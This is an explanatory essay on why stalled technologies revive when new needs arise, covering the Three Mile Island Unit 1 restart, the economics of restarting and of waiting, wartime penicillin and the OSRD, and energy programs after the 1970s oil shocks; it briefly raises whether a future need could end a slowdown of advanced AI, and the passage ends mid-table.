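# How new needs revive stalled technologies, and what could end a slowdown of AI

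## How a new need can restart a stalled technology

A stalled technology works at least in part, but its development or use has slowed or stopped because of cost, rules, opposition or lack of interest. Some stalled technologies stay idle for good. Others return when an outside change, such as a war, an embargo, an epidemic or a jump in demand, makes people want what the technology supplies, even if it is no cheaper, safer or better proven than when they gave it up. Penicillin, nuclear power, phage therapy (treating bacterial infections with viruses) and mRNA vaccines have all roughly followed this pattern. Since 2023, researchers and company heads have proposed a deliberate slowdown of the most capable AI systems, and a later need could end that kind of stall too.

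The Unit 1 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, is a simple example. It entered service in 1974 and stood next to Unit 2, which partly melted down in 1979. In its last year, Unit 1 produced power at full capacity 96.3% of the time, according to its owner, Constellation (2024), but it closed on September 20, 2019, for economic reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *A nuclear accident made Three Mile Island infamous* that many American reactors were closing in those years because they could not compete with natural gas and subsidized wind and solar power.

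Exactly five years after the closure, Constellation announced that it would restart the reactor and that Microsoft would buy the power for 20 years to help match what its data centers use. Workers are restoring the turbine, the generator, the main transformer and the cooling and control systems at the plant, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The buyers have changed since the plant closed. The Associated Press reported in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) that technology companies will now pay a premium for carbon-free power from plants that closed largely because their electricity was too expensive.

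### Three ways a stall can end

A stall can end because the objection to the technology is resolved, for example when engineers remove the danger, costs fall, or a trial supplies the missing evidence. It can also end because opponents lose power through an election, a court ruling or the repeal of a ban, without their objection being resolved. Finally, a new need can outweigh an objection that still stands. A new need is a change in outside circumstances that makes the technology more valuable without changing the technology itself. A sudden one, such as an embargo or a pandemic, is a shock.

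Of these kinds of revival, revival by need leaves a technology in the weakest position, because its earlier opponents can still make the same case, as they do at Three Mile Island. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that engineers designed most US plants for the natural disasters of 1970 to 1990, and that climate change has since made extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman thinks owners could restore the closed plants properly if they set the right level of safety and paid for it, but that they are not doing so. The United States also has no plan for disposing of its radioactive waste. However, Unit 1 closed because of cost rather than these objections, and restarting the reactor does not make it cheaper to run.

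In practice the three endings overlap. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that fewer environmental groups oppose nuclear power than in the past, and about half a dozen states have lifted moratoriums on new plants, so opposition has also weakened. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, partly answers the worry about old equipment by saying that owners have already replaced most components other than the reactor vessels and the cement. But without the demand from data centers, it is hard to see anyone spending money on Unit 1, however much the opposition had weakened.

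### Weighing the benefit against the objection

A simple comparison captures the decision. Let B be the benefit of using a technology, C the cost of running it and W the weight that decision-makers give to objections other than cost, all in the same units. The technology goes ahead when

B > C + W

and stalls when B is smaller than that sum. Suppose B is 40, C is 35 and W is 15. The sum is 50, so the technology stalls. A shock then lifts B to 60, and the technology goes ahead with C still at 35 and W still at 15. Nobody has refuted anything. When the shock passes and B returns to 40, the comparison comes out as it did at first, and the technology stalls again.

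A revival survives only if it leaves at least one of the terms changed. Years of production may have lowered C, and a long record without accidents may have lowered W. A contract, a law or new users may keep B above its old level after the emergency ends. Money already spent can also help, but less than one might expect.

This comparison simplifies the politics. Danger and money have no common unit, and the people who decide weigh different things, such as revenue for an owner and risk for a regulator. For the owner, a legal ban is equivalent to an infinite W until legislators repeal it. A shock can also change W. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan raised it for nuclear power, and an emergency may lower it if people come to fear the shortage more than the hazard. Such a fall doesn't resolve the objection, and W is likely to rise again once the fear of shortage passes.

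### The restart threshold

Restarting an idle technology has a cost, R, spread over the output that follows. Restarting therefore pays only if B > C + R + W, while a technology already in use needs only B > C + W. The restart threshold is the price or value at which it pays to bring back an idle technology, and R is the first reason it is higher than the level needed to keep the same technology running.

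A reactor like Unit 1 gives a sense of the size of R. Assume a capacity of 835 MW, a restart bill of $1.6 billion, 20 years in which to earn it back, a return of 8% a year and output at 90% of capacity. The equal yearly payment that recovers the bill is

$1.6 billion × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ $163 million.

The plant generates 835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 6.58 million MWh a year, so the payment comes to about $25 per MWh. The owner of the idle reactor therefore needs a price about $25 per MWh higher than the owner of an identical reactor that never closed, who has to cover only the running costs.

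The company's own figures support the $1.6 billion. Constellation's presentation for investors, *Crane Clean Energy Center* (2024), gives forecasts from the start of the project for capital spending of $75 million in 2024, $350 million in 2025, $625 million in 2026, $425 million in 2027 and $125 million in 2028, which add up to that sum. Constellation also expected more output than the example assumes, 7 million MWh a year, and a return above a "double-digit" threshold before any borrowing. Each assumption affects the result, and some affect it considerably.

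| Assumption changed | Addition to the price needed, per MWh |
|---|---|
| None | $25 |
| Output of 7 million MWh a year | $23 |
| Return of 5% instead of 8% | $20 |
| Return of 10% instead of 8% | $29 |
| 8% interest on the yearly spending until a 2028 opening | $29 |
| Seven years of operation instead of 20 | $47 |

The 5% row matters because the government is helping Constellation borrow at a low rate. According to Constellation's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to investors, the Department of Energy has guaranteed a loan of up to $1 billion at 0.375 percentage points above the yield on US Treasury bonds. Cheap credit lowers R, so a government can bring a restart closer without changing the price of electricity.

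The last row covers the case where regulators refuse to extend the reactor's license. The previous license ran to April 2034, and Constellation now expects to reopen the reactor in 2027, World Nuclear News reported in *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The company intends to seek an extension to 2054. Without it, Constellation would have about seven years to recover the money, and the addition to the price would nearly double.

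### Why owners wait

When future prices are uncertain, the margin needed to justify an immediate restart is higher than even $25 per MWh. Suppose the owner expects a margin of $30 per MWh over running costs. Restarting at once would bring an expected profit of about $340 million in present value. But suppose the owner will learn in a year whether the margin for the next two decades will be $45 or $15, each equally likely. An owner who waits can restart only if the margin is $45, which makes waiting worth about $600 million today. With these invented prices, the expected margin would have to reach about $38 before an immediate restart became the better choice.

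The economist Avinash Dixit worked out the general problem in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). He considered a firm whose selling price follows a random walk, meaning that its past movements give no clue to its next one. The firm can switch between idle and active at a cost, and the solution is a pair of trigger prices. An idle firm enters only when the price exceeds the running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry. An active firm leaves only when the price has dropped below the running cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the triggers a firm stays in its current state, so two identical plants facing the same price can be in opposite states because of their history. This effect, called hysteresis, was significant in Dixit's numerical solutions even when the cost of switching was small.

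This fits the way firms wait to invest until prices are well above full long-run cost, and keep operating for long periods at a loss. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) contrasts this behavior with the standard theory of investment. Unit 1 shows why operating at a loss can make sense. Nobody could have known in 2019 that the reactor would be restarted eight years later for $1.6 billion. But an owner who had known would have done better to keep it running at a loss of up to about $150 million a year, or $23 per MWh, than to close it, leaving aside the upkeep of the idle plant.

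A power purchase agreement, a long contract in which a buyer commits to take a plant's electricity on agreed terms, removes much of the owner's reason to wait. Microsoft has agreed to take the plant's full output for 20 years at a fixed price, so the owner no longer has to guess what the electricity will sell for. In the invented example, such a contract would lower the threshold from $38 to $25. It can therefore lead an owner to restart a plant when a spell of high market prices would not. The buyer takes on the risk that the need will fade.

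Firms treat research differently from plants they have already built. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a firm running a research project with unpredictable results may abandon it quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while still expecting a profit. If so, a drug or vaccine program can stall earlier than its prospects justify, and promising work may be lying unused when a later shock comes.

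### When the need falls again

If a technology stalled before anyone had paid to start it, its benefit may always have been large enough to justify continuing it (above C + W) but too small to justify starting it (below C + R + W). A shock that gets R paid once can leave such a technology in permanent use, even if the need disappears entirely.

Unit 1 is different because it was already running in 2019 and closed anyway. At the prices people then expected, B did not cover C + W, even with no restart to pay for. The money now going into the plant would keep it open if the price of power fell partway. If the price returned to its old level and no contract held it up, the owner would have the same reason to close the reactor again.

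R also depends on what survives the idle years. About a dozen US nuclear plants closed in the decade before 2024. Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most were probably beyond revival, because their owners had dismantled the reactors and removed the other equipment or let it decay. Palisades, in Michigan, avoided this because its new owner, the decommissioning firm Holtec, agreed to take only reversible steps. Holtec has also had inquiries about Indian Point in New York and Pilgrim in Massachusetts, but its spokesman said "Probably not", because the company had already cut up those reactors. Whatever the size of the shock, a stalled technology is much easier to restart if its equipment, staff and permits are still in place.

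### Induced innovation

A shock can also lead people to invent things. Induced innovation is the idea that a rise in the price of something leads inventors to look for ways to use less of it or replace it. The British economist John Hicks gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he called a change in relative prices a spur to invention, and particularly to invention that economizes on whatever has become expensive. Hicks was writing about labor and capital, but the argument also applies to oil or electricity, and economists later tested it on energy. He distinguished inventing new methods from the simpler response of adopting known methods that were previously unprofitable. Restarting a reactor is an example of the simpler response. Some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, and users can be expected to drop them when prices fall back. Others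 would have been profitable at the old prices too, had anyone known of them, so users have no reason to drop them when prices fall back. Hicks thought these lasting inventions were "perhaps not very common", and expected them to matter most in industries that had long kept to conservative methods.

### Four questions for each case

Whether a revival lasts therefore depends on facts that differ from case to case, and four questions bring them out.

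1. Why had the technology stalled? If nobody had ever paid to start it, one push may be enough. If people had used it and given it up, something else has to change as well.
2. What did the shock change? It may have raised the price that buyers would pay, brought in public money, loosened a rule, or made people less afraid of the technology than of going without it.
3. Did anyone answer the objection? New evidence or a better design counts as an answer. A decision to go ahead in spite of the objection does not.
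4. What outlasted the need? Candidates include factories, trained staff, laws, contracts and inventions that pay at ordinary prices. Unit 1 has yet to send any power to the grid, so in its case the answer is still some years off.

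## Penicillin and wartime research, 1928–1945

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a Scottish doctor working in London, found that a mold that had contaminated a culture dish produced a substance that stopped bacteria from multiplying. He published the finding in 1929 and called the substance penicillin, but few people took notice. Penicillin was unstable and hard to isolate from the mold, and according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, these problems raised serious doubts about whether it could ever be used as a medicine. For about ten years, no drug company developed it.

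Unlike nuclear power later, penicillin had no organized opponents. In the earlier comparison's terms, W was close to zero and the obstacle was C, because nobody knew how to make a useful quantity at a reasonable cost. Doctors also had other treatments. Some used phage therapy, which antibiotics later displaced in most Western countries. In the 1930s, German chemists introduced the sulfa drugs, which worked against a range of bacterial diseases but were toxic and of little use for many battlefield ailments.

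The work that ended the stall began as scientific research rather than a war project. From 1939 a laboratory at Oxford University under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain worked on purifying penicillin and was the first to succeed. In May 1940 the group gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. The untreated mice died within a day and the treated ones survived. In February 1941 the group treated a policeman with a severe infection, who improved for several days, then relapsed and died after the penicillin ran out. The drug evidently worked in the body, but Oxford could not make enough of it for proper trials. Florey and Chain also could not persuade British drug companies to produce it in wartime, as the economists Gross and Sampat recount in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022).

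### From the laboratory to the factory

In June 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mold to the United States. They got help from a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff already knew how to grow molds at high yield. *The Discovery of Penicillin* describes two advances that followed. The first was a new growth medium, corn steep liquor, a waste product of cornstarch manufacture that was abundant in the Midwest. It raised output far above what the Oxford team had achieved. The second was a better mold. Of the 1,000 *Penicillium* strains in the department's collection, only one besides Fleming's made penicillin. A third strain, from a moldy cantaloupe in a market, made six times as much as Fleming's, and manufacturers eventually used it for mass production.

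They also needed a way to grow the mold in large tanks. *What's in a Name?* credits the beer industry's experience of fermentation. The citric acid industry's experience, which grew out of a shortage in the First World War, also turned out to be useful. According to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, Pfizer had been making citric acid from another mold since 1919, after the war interrupted exports of Italian citrus fruit.

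Companies were reluctant to build the plants needed to use the better methods. Penicillin was a known molecule, so manufacturers could hope to patent production processes but not the drug itself. Florey had meanwhile met A. N. Richards, who headed the medical committee of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which directed civilian research for the war. In late 1941 the committee brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together with the Peoria laboratory. It passed technical information between the firms, obtained antitrust waivers so they could cooperate, and helped them get scarce equipment.

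The firms paid for this early work themselves. Another agency, the War Production Board, led the building of large plants. It provided materials, expertise and some money, and eventually recruited 20 firms, while the government's Defense Plant Corporation supported construction. A major aim was to have enough penicillin for the Normandy landings on June 6, 1944, according to the article *Alexander Fleming*.

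Gross and Sampat's monthly output figures, mostly from a 1946 history of the OSRD, show how quickly supply grew. Treating one patient then took about one million units.

| Date | Units produced per month | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

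The cost of producing 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1, which cut the cost of a typical treatment from about $200 to less than $10. Wartime need had led people to remove the obstacle that had stalled penicillin. Civilians also get bacterial infections, so demand did not depend on the war continuing.

Urgent need was not enough to solve every problem, however. The OSRD's medical committee also tried to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, without the mold, and enlisted nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Some scientists promised results in months, but the effort failed, and the program closed once the mold-based process had succeeded. Both efforts had the same sponsor and served the same need, so the difference in outcome must lie mainly in the difficulty of the chemistry. Researchers did not establish the structure of the molecule until 1945. What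 chemists learned from the program later helped others develop partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

### How the OSRD worked

Before the war the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The idea of large-scale public funding for science had itself stalled, because nobody had found a way to satisfy both scientists, who wanted autonomy, and taxpayers, who wanted accountability. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee on military research. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. By the end of the 1945–46 fiscal year the agency had spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

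The OSRD ran few laboratories of its own and bought research through contracts. A contractor agreed to study a stated problem and report by a certain date, but chose the method. Contracts often ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The OSRD also reimbursed overheads, which was new. Several companies refused to sign the first contracts because these let the government alone decide who would own an invention. The OSRD then offered many firms the first right to patent their inventions, while the government kept a free license for military use. The government kept stronger rights over most university and medical research.

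Officials put speed ahead of cost and of spreading the money fairly. They favored institutions that already had the people and equipment. They could review a project within a week, and they sent letters of intent so that work could begin weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. As a result, funding was highly concentrated, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone receiving 23%, mostly for radar.

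When nobody knew which approach would work, the OSRD often paid for several at once. In May 1942 it was funding five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and the project's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had been proven. By mid-1943 they had dropped two. For malaria, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Their most important new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war, and the army relied on atabrine, which was already on sale before the war. Parallel attempts can also discourage investment. Some penicillin manufacturers allegedly delayed building plants because synthetic penicillin might make them worthless.

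Besides supporting research, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had one office that found manufacturers to make trial batches and another that sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use new equipment. For penicillin, the OSRD's medical committee organized the clinical trials. Hospitals received the drug free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Much of what historians know about the OSRD comes from people who worked there and had their own views on postwar science policy, so Gross and Sampat advise reading these accounts with caution.

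### The effect on later invention and employment

The OSRD closed after the war. To study whether its research had lasting effects beyond the inventions themselves, Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, assembled records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the agency had funded, including some from the atomic bomb project. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

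They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD's share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948. Among clusters with at least one OSRD patent, they then estimated, for every year from 1931 to 1970,

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

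The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and technologies, and the year effect removes changes common to all clusters. For each year, β measures how much more the heavily funded clusters patented than the lightly funded ones, relative to the gap in 1930.

Before 1940, β was close to zero, so the two groups had been growing at similar rates. It rose during the war, fell back briefly, and then climbed for more than two decades. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with an estimated 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. When clusters without OSRD patents were included in the comparison, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year by 1970 than the unfunded ones. Middlesex County, where MIT hosted the main radar laboratory, is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to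 their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times their prewar number.

In 1980, counties that had produced OSRD patents also had roughly 90% more jobs in related electrical and electronics industries than counties that had not. Gross and Sampat are more cautious about this result because they had no prewar employment figures to compare it with. The effects on patenting and industry lasted until at least the 1970s.

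Two facts count against the idea that the OSRD simply picked places and technologies that were about to flourish anyway. First, it chose projects for their value in winning the war. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for instance, because he thought rockets would matter only in later wars. Second, growth rates were similar before 1940. But these facts don't rule it out, since most of the effect came from electrical technology and electronics, which might have boomed after the war in the same places without the OSRD.

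After the war, patenting in the classes where the OSRD had been most active rose over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France, relative to classes the agency had not funded. This suggests that wartime research changed the direction of American invention as a whole. Within the United States, part of the gap between heavily and lightly funded clusters may reflect research moving from one place to another, because patenting declined in the lightly funded ones. The gains came entirely from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s.

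### Why a temporary shock had lasting effects

Direct follow-up work on wartime inventions does not seem to explain the growth. Patents that cited OSRD patents did not account for it, and nor, for the most part, did patents by the agency's former contractors. Continued military spending during the Cold War is another plausible cause, and government-funded patents did increase in these clusters. But privately funded patents grew at a similar rate, and the OSRD effect was about as large where later government funding was low as where it was high.

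Gross and Sampat conclude that the clusters had begun to sustain themselves. The war had brought together researchers, firms and laboratories with experience of new technologies, which attracted others to the same places. Established companies moved research there, new firms appeared, and inventors increasingly cited their neighbors' patents. The leading company's share of local patents fell as more firms joined in. The effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university. Gross and Sampat support this explanation partly by ruling out alternatives, but the arrival of new firms is direct evidence for it.

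Medicine received less than 5% of the OSRD's budget, and its larger effects also came after the war. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat found that the medical program had mixed results during the war, but that science grew rapidly afterwards in the areas it had supported. The program also encouraged new drug development and influenced how the National Institutes of Health funded outside research.

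University research was less able than firms to survive a loss of funding. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs declined, as did research output, after the US military withdrew much of its money from universities in the 1970s. Once a cluster existed, firms could rely on income from commercial customers, but many university laboratories had no comparable source.

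Gross and Sampat are wary of applying the wartime results to the present. The research system of 1940 was small enough for a large sum to transform it. Today's is bigger, better developed and global, and knowledge may move more easily between places. Many later attempts to create regional technology hubs have fallen short of their aims. The war also gave the OSRD an effectively unlimited budget, a united public and a military ready to use what the OSRD produced. Gross and Sampat think its methods are most relevant to acute crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and less so to climate change, where private companies would have to adopt most of the new technology and many have invested in the old.

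## Energy technologies after the oil shocks, 1973–2003

Unlike penicillin, the energy technologies that governments took up in the 1970s owed much of their value to temporarily high oil prices. The price of oil rose about thirteenfold between January 1973 and April 1981, but by August 1986 it had fallen by nearly three-quarters from its peak.

The United States was vulnerable to losing an oil supplier in the early 1970s. Demand for oil was growing and American wells had little spare capacity, according to the Chicago Fed's *The 1973 Oil Crisis* (1994). In October 1973, during a war with Israel, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. The price rose from $2.90 a barrel before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974, according to Corbett's *Oil Shock of 1973-74*. The producers lifted the embargo that March, but the price stayed high. A second shock followed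 in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution, when exporters cut production again. The Chicago Fed's figures for crude oil imported into the United States show both shocks and the later fall.

| Date | Average import price per barrel |
|---|---|
| January 1973 | $2.75 |
| March 1974 | $11.10 |
| 1978 | about $13.50 |
| April 1981 | $36.95 |
| January 1986 | nearly $26 |
| August 1986 | about $10 |

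Gately (1986) calculated in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* that, adjusted for inflation, oil cost about as much in the first half of 1986 as it had just before the first shock. For most of the next eight years, it cost between $15 and $20 a barrel.

High oil prices had helped to bring prices back down. Consumers saved oil or switched to other fuels, and companies opened new fields in Mexico, Alaska and the North Sea. Members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, then began secretly selling more than their quotas. An energy program that took ten years to build was therefore likely to open in a very different market from the one its planners had expected.

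### French nuclear power

In 1973 France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, and it lacked the coal of Britain or West Germany, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. It had little nuclear capacity, but officials had already settled the main technical argument. In 1970 the state electricity company, EDF, won a long dispute with the state nuclear agency and replaced a French reactor design with an American one licensed from Westinghouse. According to *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009), France's energy officials agreed on a large expansion even before the embargo; the shock then made their plan a national priority.

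French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced orders for about 13 GW of reactors within two years. Works in Progress counts 16 reactors ordered in 1974, while Grubler counts six. EDF then ordered five or six a year, using a standard design for each series. Reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in a sample of American reactors. By 2000 France had 58 reactors, which produced close to 80% of its electricity.

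The reactors cost €96 billion in 2010 money, including €13 billion of interest during construction, according to *Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (2012), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes. Researchers disagree about how fast the cost per MW rose. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, estimated from yearly spending totals that it had increased 2.5 times even before the last four reactors, which cost even more per MW. The auditors' figures show a smaller rise, from €1.07 million per MW in 1978 to €2.06 million at one of the last two plants and €1.37 million at the other. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used the audited costs and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the escalation. It also found that builders learned from repeating the same type of reactor. The audited figures deserve more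 weight because they come from EDF's accounts.

French demand for electricity fell short of forecasts before oil became cheap. In 1973 an official commission predicted that France would use 400 TWh in 1985 and 750 TWh in 2000, but it used about 300 and 430. EDF's debt reached nearly twice its annual turnover in the early 1980s. President Mitterrand's government, elected in 1981 after promising to reconsider the nuclear program, ordered fewer reactors but kept building them, partly to preserve the industry's skills. After 1986 EDF ordered only two more. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear output and encouraged electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes.

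A rough calculation shows why cheap oil did not close the reactors. A barrel of oil holds about 1.7 MWh of heat, and a power station turns perhaps 38% of that into electricity, or 0.65 MWh. The fuel alone costs about $57 per MWh when oil is $37 a barrel, and about $15 when it is $10. Grubler puts the running cost of the French reactors at 0.13 francs per kWh in 1998 money, or roughly $15 per MWh at 1986 prices and exchange rates. Running a finished reactor therefore cost about the same as fuelling an oil-fired station even in the month of 1986 when oil was cheapest, and clearly less once oil returned to $15 or $20.

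The objections to nuclear power remained. Public opposition grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded after some protests turned violent and it became clear that protests would not change policy. Nuclear waste still had no permanent storage site in 2012. By then, France's waste agency had raised its estimate for building one from €16.5 billion to €36 billion, though the nuclear companies disputed the higher figure.

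The program failed with fast breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run. Planners had expected to need 20 of them by 2000, but the only large one, Superphénix, had a major sodium leak in 1987 and shut down permanently at the end of 1996. The same government and institutions had backed the successful reactors, so political support could not make up for a design that did not work reliably.

### Danish wind power

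Wind power had stalled in Denmark before the oil shocks, although an earlier fuel shortage had briefly revived it. In 1918, 120 wind-powered plants supplied 3% of the country's electricity, and in the 1920s tens of thousands of farms had small turbines, according to *Blowing in the wind*, a history of the Danish industry. Farmers gave them up for engines and electric motors. The turbines had a small revival during the Second World War, when fuel was scarce, but interest dwindled again as imports resumed. In the 1950s the engineer Johannes Juul developed a simple, robust turbine, but it found no market while oil was cheap.

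By 1973 imported oil supplied more than 90% of Denmark's energy, an even greater dependence than France's. The government first responded by replacing oil with coal and proposing nuclear power. *30 Years of Policies for Wind Energy*, a history by the international energy bodies IRENA and GWEC, reports that the electricity companies had found 16 possible sites for reactors by 1974. An anti-nuclear movement campaigned against them for 11 years, and in March 1985 parliament excluded nuclear power from its energy plans. In terms of the earlier comparison, B jumped by a similar amount in Denmark and France, but the Danes gave much more weight to W. The campaigners had also promoted wind as an alternative, so their opposition to nuclear power helped wind power.

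Denmark, which never had a single wind budget comparable to the French program, used taxes on electricity to pay for research. From 1979 the state also covered 30% of the cost of turbines that had passed tests at a national center. The testing requirement gave manufacturers a reason to build machines that lasted. Vestas, a maker of farm equipment, sold its first turbine in 1979. According to the company's history, *From 1971-1986*, a storm broke a blade in 1980, and Vestas stopped production for a year, compensated its customers and began making its own fiberglass parts.

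The government reduced the construction grant in steps and ended it in 1988, after turbines had become cheaper and more reliable. By then other support had taken its place. Utilities had to connect turbines, buy their power at a "fair price" and build 100 MW of wind capacity themselves between 1986 and 1990. By 2001, more than 100,000 families belonged to local wind cooperatives. Capacity reached about 300 MW around the end of the 1980s and 3,115 MW in 2003, when wind supplied 16% of the country's electricity. Almost all of this growth took place while oil was cheap.

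Growth in Danish wind capacity nearly stopped after a new government replaced the fixed price for wind power with the market price plus a capped premium, and dropped the guaranteed connection to the grid. Capacity grew by only 43 MW between the end of 2003 and the end of 2008, although the price of oil rose to a record in those years. By then, the terms on which utilities bought wind power mattered far more to its growth in Denmark than the price of oil.

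### Brazilian ethanol

Brazil imported about four-fifths of its oil in 1973. It also had a large sugar industry, which needed new customers after the world sugar price fell from its 1974 peak. Drivers had used small amounts of cane ethanol in gasoline since the 1930s. In November 1975 the military government launched Proálcool, a program of cheap loans for distilleries and guaranteed purchases of their ethanol.

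The first phase increased the share of ethanol in gasoline. After the 1979 shock, the government persuaded carmakers to build cars that ran on ethanol alone, and it kept ethanol much cheaper than gasoline. By the mid-1980s, more than nine in ten new cars were ethanol-only, and annual ethanol output had grown from about 0.6 billion liters to about 12 billion. Investment in cane and distilleries up to 1989 was roughly $5 billion in 2001 dollars, excluding the cost of holding down pump prices.

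Ethanol was more exposed to cheap oil than a reactor or a wind turbine, because producers had to grow, cut and process new cane every year. After 1986 Brazil's government reduced what it paid them, and output stopped growing while millions of drivers still depended on the fuel. World sugar prices then rose, which made sugar a better use for the cane. Filling stations ran short of ethanol around 1990, and the country had to import some. Buyers turned away from ethanol-only cars, which made up less than 1% of new sales by the later 1990s.

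Brazil's ethanol program survived in a reduced form because the law still required gasoline to contain ethanol, usually more than a fifth, which kept distilleries and fuel pumps in use. In March 2003 Volkswagen introduced a Brazilian car that could run on ethanol, gasoline or any mixture of the two, and within a few years most new cars there could do the same. These cars contributed to ethanol's second rise because owners no longer had to worry about ethanol shortages, a concern that dated from its first rise.

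### American synthetic fuels and oil shale

Synthetic fuels are substitutes for oil or natural gas, often made from coal. Oil shale is a rock that releases oil when heated. Colorado has enormous deposits of it, and investors rushed to them around the time of the First World War but left when ordinary oil became plentiful.

The second oil shock brought the investors back. In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to share the risk with private companies through loan and price guarantees. Congress gave it access to about $20 billion at first, and possibly $88 billion in all, and set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. The same year Exxon bought a majority share of the Colony oil shale project in western Colorado, which was to produce about 47,000 barrels a day.

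The Colony project never produced commercial oil. Its estimated cost rose above $5 billion, and Exxon canceled it on May 2, 1982, after spending roughly $1 billion. More than 2,000 people lost their jobs. Exxon faced rising costs for a plant that would need high oil prices for decades, and it could still avoid most of the expense by stopping. Cheap oil did not directly end the project, since oil still cost around $30 a barrel.

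The Synthetic Fuels Corporation spent only a small part of its money. Congress abolished it, and it closed in April 1986 with national output of synthetic fuel far below the target. One large plant outlasted it, the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which makes gas from coal and had opened in 1984 at a cost of about $2 billion. Its owners defaulted on a federally guaranteed loan the next year and lost their money. The government took over the plant and sold it in 1988 for a small fraction of what it had cost. The new owner had to cover little more than the running costs, and the plant kept producing gas for decades.

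Federal research on synthetic fuels produced inventions, but apparently not very useful ones. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 1998), a draft study of American energy patents, found that government money increased patenting in coal gasification, but that later inventors seldom cited the patents of that period. Popp concluded that the government had kept funding a technology with limited prospects. Urgent need and a willing sponsor were not enough to make the technology succeed, as was also the case with synthetic penicillin.

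### American solar power and Californian wind

The United States also supported solar and wind power through research, tax credits and purchase contracts. According to Popp, the Department of Energy spent over $50 billion on energy research of all kinds in the 25 years after 1973, much of it during the crises. After 1980 the Reagan administration cut this budget sharply and ended support for bringing new technologies to market.

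The boom in wind farm construction happened mostly in California. Federal and state tax credits together could cover nearly half the cost of a wind project. A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy power from independent producers, and California's regulators offered long contracts, many with prices fixed for ten years on the assumption that oil would stay expensive. The state had more than 1,000 MW of wind capacity by the end of 1986.

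Much of the equipment came from Denmark. Europeans shipped more than 2,000 turbines in 1985, most of them Danish, according to Wind Works' *European Experience*. Vestas depended heavily on one Californian developer, Zond, which ordered 155 turbines in 1981, 550 in 1982 and 1,200 in 1985. The last order had to arrive by December 1, but the shipping company went bankrupt and the turbines were late. Zond refused them and could not pay for those it already had. The federal tax credits expired at the end of 1985. In October 1986 Vestas suspended payments to its creditors, although there was nothing wrong with the turbines, according to its own history.

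IRENA and GWEC credit the Danish utilities' 100 MW agreement with supporting the wind industry after the American market collapsed. Vestas returned as a company making only wind turbines. American manufacturers had no comparable home market, and the largest, Kenetech, filed for bankruptcy in 1996.

The American solar industry had a similar history. Sales of solar water heaters collapsed when the household tax credit expired, also at the end of 1985. Luz built nine solar thermal power plants in the Californian desert between 1984 and 1990, with a total capacity of about 350 MW, and went bankrupt in 1991. The plants kept running under their contracts, as Dixit's model would predict for a price between its two triggers.

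### What separated the survivors

The table compares the five programs at about the time oil prices collapsed. The entries are judgments, and some leave out large differences within a program.

| Program | Share of cost already sunk | Running cost against oil | Guaranteed buyers | Domestic industry | Public support after 1986 | Position by 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear | High | Equal or lower | Yes, a state monopoly | Strong | Continued | Nearly 80% of electricity, few new orders after 1986 |
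| Danish wind | High per turbine, but few turbines built | Lower | Yes, utilities had to buy | Strong | Continued until 2002–03 | 16% of electricity, growth about to stop |
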